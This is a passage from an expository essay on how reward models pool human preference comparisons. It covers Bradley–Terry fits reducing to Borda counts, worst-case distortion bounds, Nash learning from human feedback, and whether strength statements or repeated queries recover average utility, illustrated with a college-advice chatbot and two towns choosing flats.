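Developers of reward models usually skip these questions and fit one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's comparisons. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that the fitted utilities rank options by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory that gives the average share of comparisons each option would win against the others. The proof assumes that every pair is equally common in the data and that each option's score can vary freely.

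Halpern and colleagues explain that, at the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each option equals its actual average win rate. The predicted rate rises with the option's score, so of any two options, the one with the higher score must win more often. They trace the underlying equation back to Zermelo's work on chess ratings.

The Borda count can favour a mild majority over an intense minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer other advice to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that these users make up 80% of the total and each gains 1 point of utility when other advice replaces the grant information, while the remaining 20%, who are low-income, each lose 20 points on the same scale. If everyone answers consistently,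 the other advice wins 80% of comparisons and the fitted model scores it log 4, or about 1.4, higher. But replacing the grant information lowers average utility by 3.2 points, and the fit would be the same even if the low-income students lost 2,000 points each.

When people choose with some random error, the result depends a little on how strong their preferences are. If the students follow individual Bradley–Terry models, with one point of utility equal to one unit in the model, the high-income students choose the other advice only 73% of the time, and that advice wins 58% of all comparisons instead of 80%. The majority would lose if its preference were weaker than about 0.5 points, but above that level it wins however much the minority cares.

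With more than two options, the Borda count in effect treats each place in a ranking as one unit of preference strength. Suppose 60 people rank three answers a, b, c and 40 rank them b, c, a. Answer a beats each of the others by 60 to 40, and b beats c by 100 to 0. The average win rates are 60% for a, 70% for b and 20% for c, so the fitted model puts b first although most people prefer a. The 40 people who put b two places above a contribute 80 units in favor of b, while the 60 who put a one place above b contribute only 60 in favor of a.

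The number of places between two answers is a poor measure of strength here, because c could be a slightly worse copy of b. Without the copy, a would come first. Halpern and colleagues warn that this matters for language models, which often produce many versions of the same answer. They describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with close neighbours, but the developer must decide what counts as close. They also explain that a model's ranking can stop matching the Borda count when scores depend on shared parameters, as they do in real reward models. The model may then rank one answer above another even though every annotator prefers the other.

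### How much average utility pooling can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the worst-case loss by a method's distortion, which is the largest possible ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model, with utility differences multiplied by β. A higher β means more consistent choices. At β = 5, a person picks an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 99.3% of the time.

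If each person answers only one question, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many options. This limit is about 2.5 at β = 5 and 5 at β = 10, and collecting answers from more people doesn't lower it.

The proof uses a population much like the chatbot's users. Suppose 20% of people value option a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 80% value a at 0 and everything else at 0.1. At β = 5, the minority chooses a almost every time, and the majority chooses the alternative 62% of the time. Option a therefore wins almost exactly half its comparisons, and so does every other option. Nothing in the data singles out a, although its average utility is 0.20 and that of every other option is 0.08. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it moves the choice probability only about four times as far from 50%.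 If choice probabilities rose linearly with utility differences, average win rates would be enough to recover average utility differences.

A Bradley–Terry fit can do worse than the limit. If the developer picks the option with the highest score, the fit's distortion at β = 5 is above 2.5 but no more than 6.4. The loss can be much larger when the trained model has to stay close to its starting point, as it usually does. Suppose β is 10 and nearly everyone values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, but two people in 10,000 value only b. Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b wins slightly more often because of those two people. If almost all the data are comparisons with c, the fit scores b above a. A trained model that can hardly ever produce c will then produce b, whose average utility is 0.0002, instead of a, whose average utility is 0.1.

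That is a 500-fold loss, but the example requires c to appear in the comparisons over 20,000 times as often as a or b. Distortion describes the worst case, and Gölz and colleagues don't estimate how often real populations come near it. Their more practical finding is that Nash learning from human feedback avoids the extra loss. This method looks for a model whose answers win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other permitted model. Its distortion never exceeds the limit above, even when the model has to stay close to its starting point.

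These results also rely on a common unit, because β is the same for everyone. If the majority in the example had a β of 10 and valued the alternatives at 0.05, their answers would be as likely as before, but the average utility of those alternatives would be half as large. Assuming that everyone's random errors are equally large therefore also sets the unit, and it makes careful people appear to have stronger preferences than they do.

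### What one answer per person cannot show

Another result that seems to contradict this limit relies on an assumed common unit. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, prove that one comparison per person is enough to find the option with the highest average utility. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features and that the analyst can ask about any mixture of features. The common unit comes from their assumption that the squares of each person's weights add up to 1, so nobody can care twice as much about everything as someone else.

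For the chatbot, the analyst would vary the grant information together with other features of the advice. High-income students would accept the grant information in return for a small improvement in another feature, while low-income students would insist on it. Each student answers only one question, but the analyst can estimate the population's average weights from the answers across many questions.

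They don't show how widely people's utilities vary around that average. Suppose that in one town half the people want quiet flats and half want lively ones, and nobody cares about light. In another town half want bright flats and half want dark ones, and nobody cares about noise. Almost any comparison of two flats splits both towns evenly. A very quiet flat that is neither bright nor dark has an average utility of 0 in both towns, but in the first it is worth 1 to half the people and −1 to the rest, while in the second it is worth 0 to everyone.

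Ge and colleagues consider an objective that subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from average utility. If the multiple is a half, the quiet flat scores −0.5 in the first town and 0 in the second. The analyst can't determine which score is right from one comparison per person. This objective concerns how one option affects different people, unlike the wish for equality across cases that Flanigan and Si found within one person's priorities.

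Asking each person two questions solves the problem. In the first question, the quieter flat is slightly brighter, and in the second, it is slightly darker. In the first town, each person chooses the quieter flat either both times or neither time. In the second town, each person chooses it exactly once. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person can reveal the whole distribution of weights, provided the analyst keeps each person's two answers together. Developers often discard the record of who gave which answer.

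A single question about strength can also be enough to tell the two towns apart. If the analyst asks who strongly prefers a quiet flat to an otherwise identical lively one, half the first town says yes and nobody in the second does. The general proof requires "strongly" to mean the same utility difference for everyone, in addition to the assumption about weights. If people in one town use the word for smaller differences, the analyst will mistake a difference in language for a difference in preferences.

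### What strength statements would add

Strength statements could reduce the loss in the chatbot example if all the students compared their preferences with the same reference gaps. The developer could ask each student whether their preference about the grant information is stronger or weaker than their preference for a clear layout over a cluttered one, and than their preference for a correct application deadline over a wrong one. Low-income students might say that their preference about the grant is stronger than their preference about the deadline, while high-income students might say that theirs is weaker than their preference about the layout.

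If the layout is worth S to every student and the deadline is worth D, including the grant information gains more than 0.2D per student on average and loses less than 0.8S, so it is better on average if D is at least four times S. Difference comparisons might show only that D is larger than S, so the developer would also need a ratio statement or a series of equal steps. The reference gaps needn't be the same for everyone, as long as the deadline matters at least four times as much to the low-income students as the layout does to the high-income students. But the students' answers about their own preferences can't establish this, because it is a judgment across people.

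Asking about strength also gives people more ways to influence the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that annotators may already have a reason to misreport which option they prefer. Gerasimou adds strengths to Random Priority, a method in which people choose items in a random order. That method gives people no reason to lie about their rankings, but his extended version can reward them for lying about strengths. A high-income student who dislikes the grant information could likewise claim to care more about removing it than about getting the deadline right.
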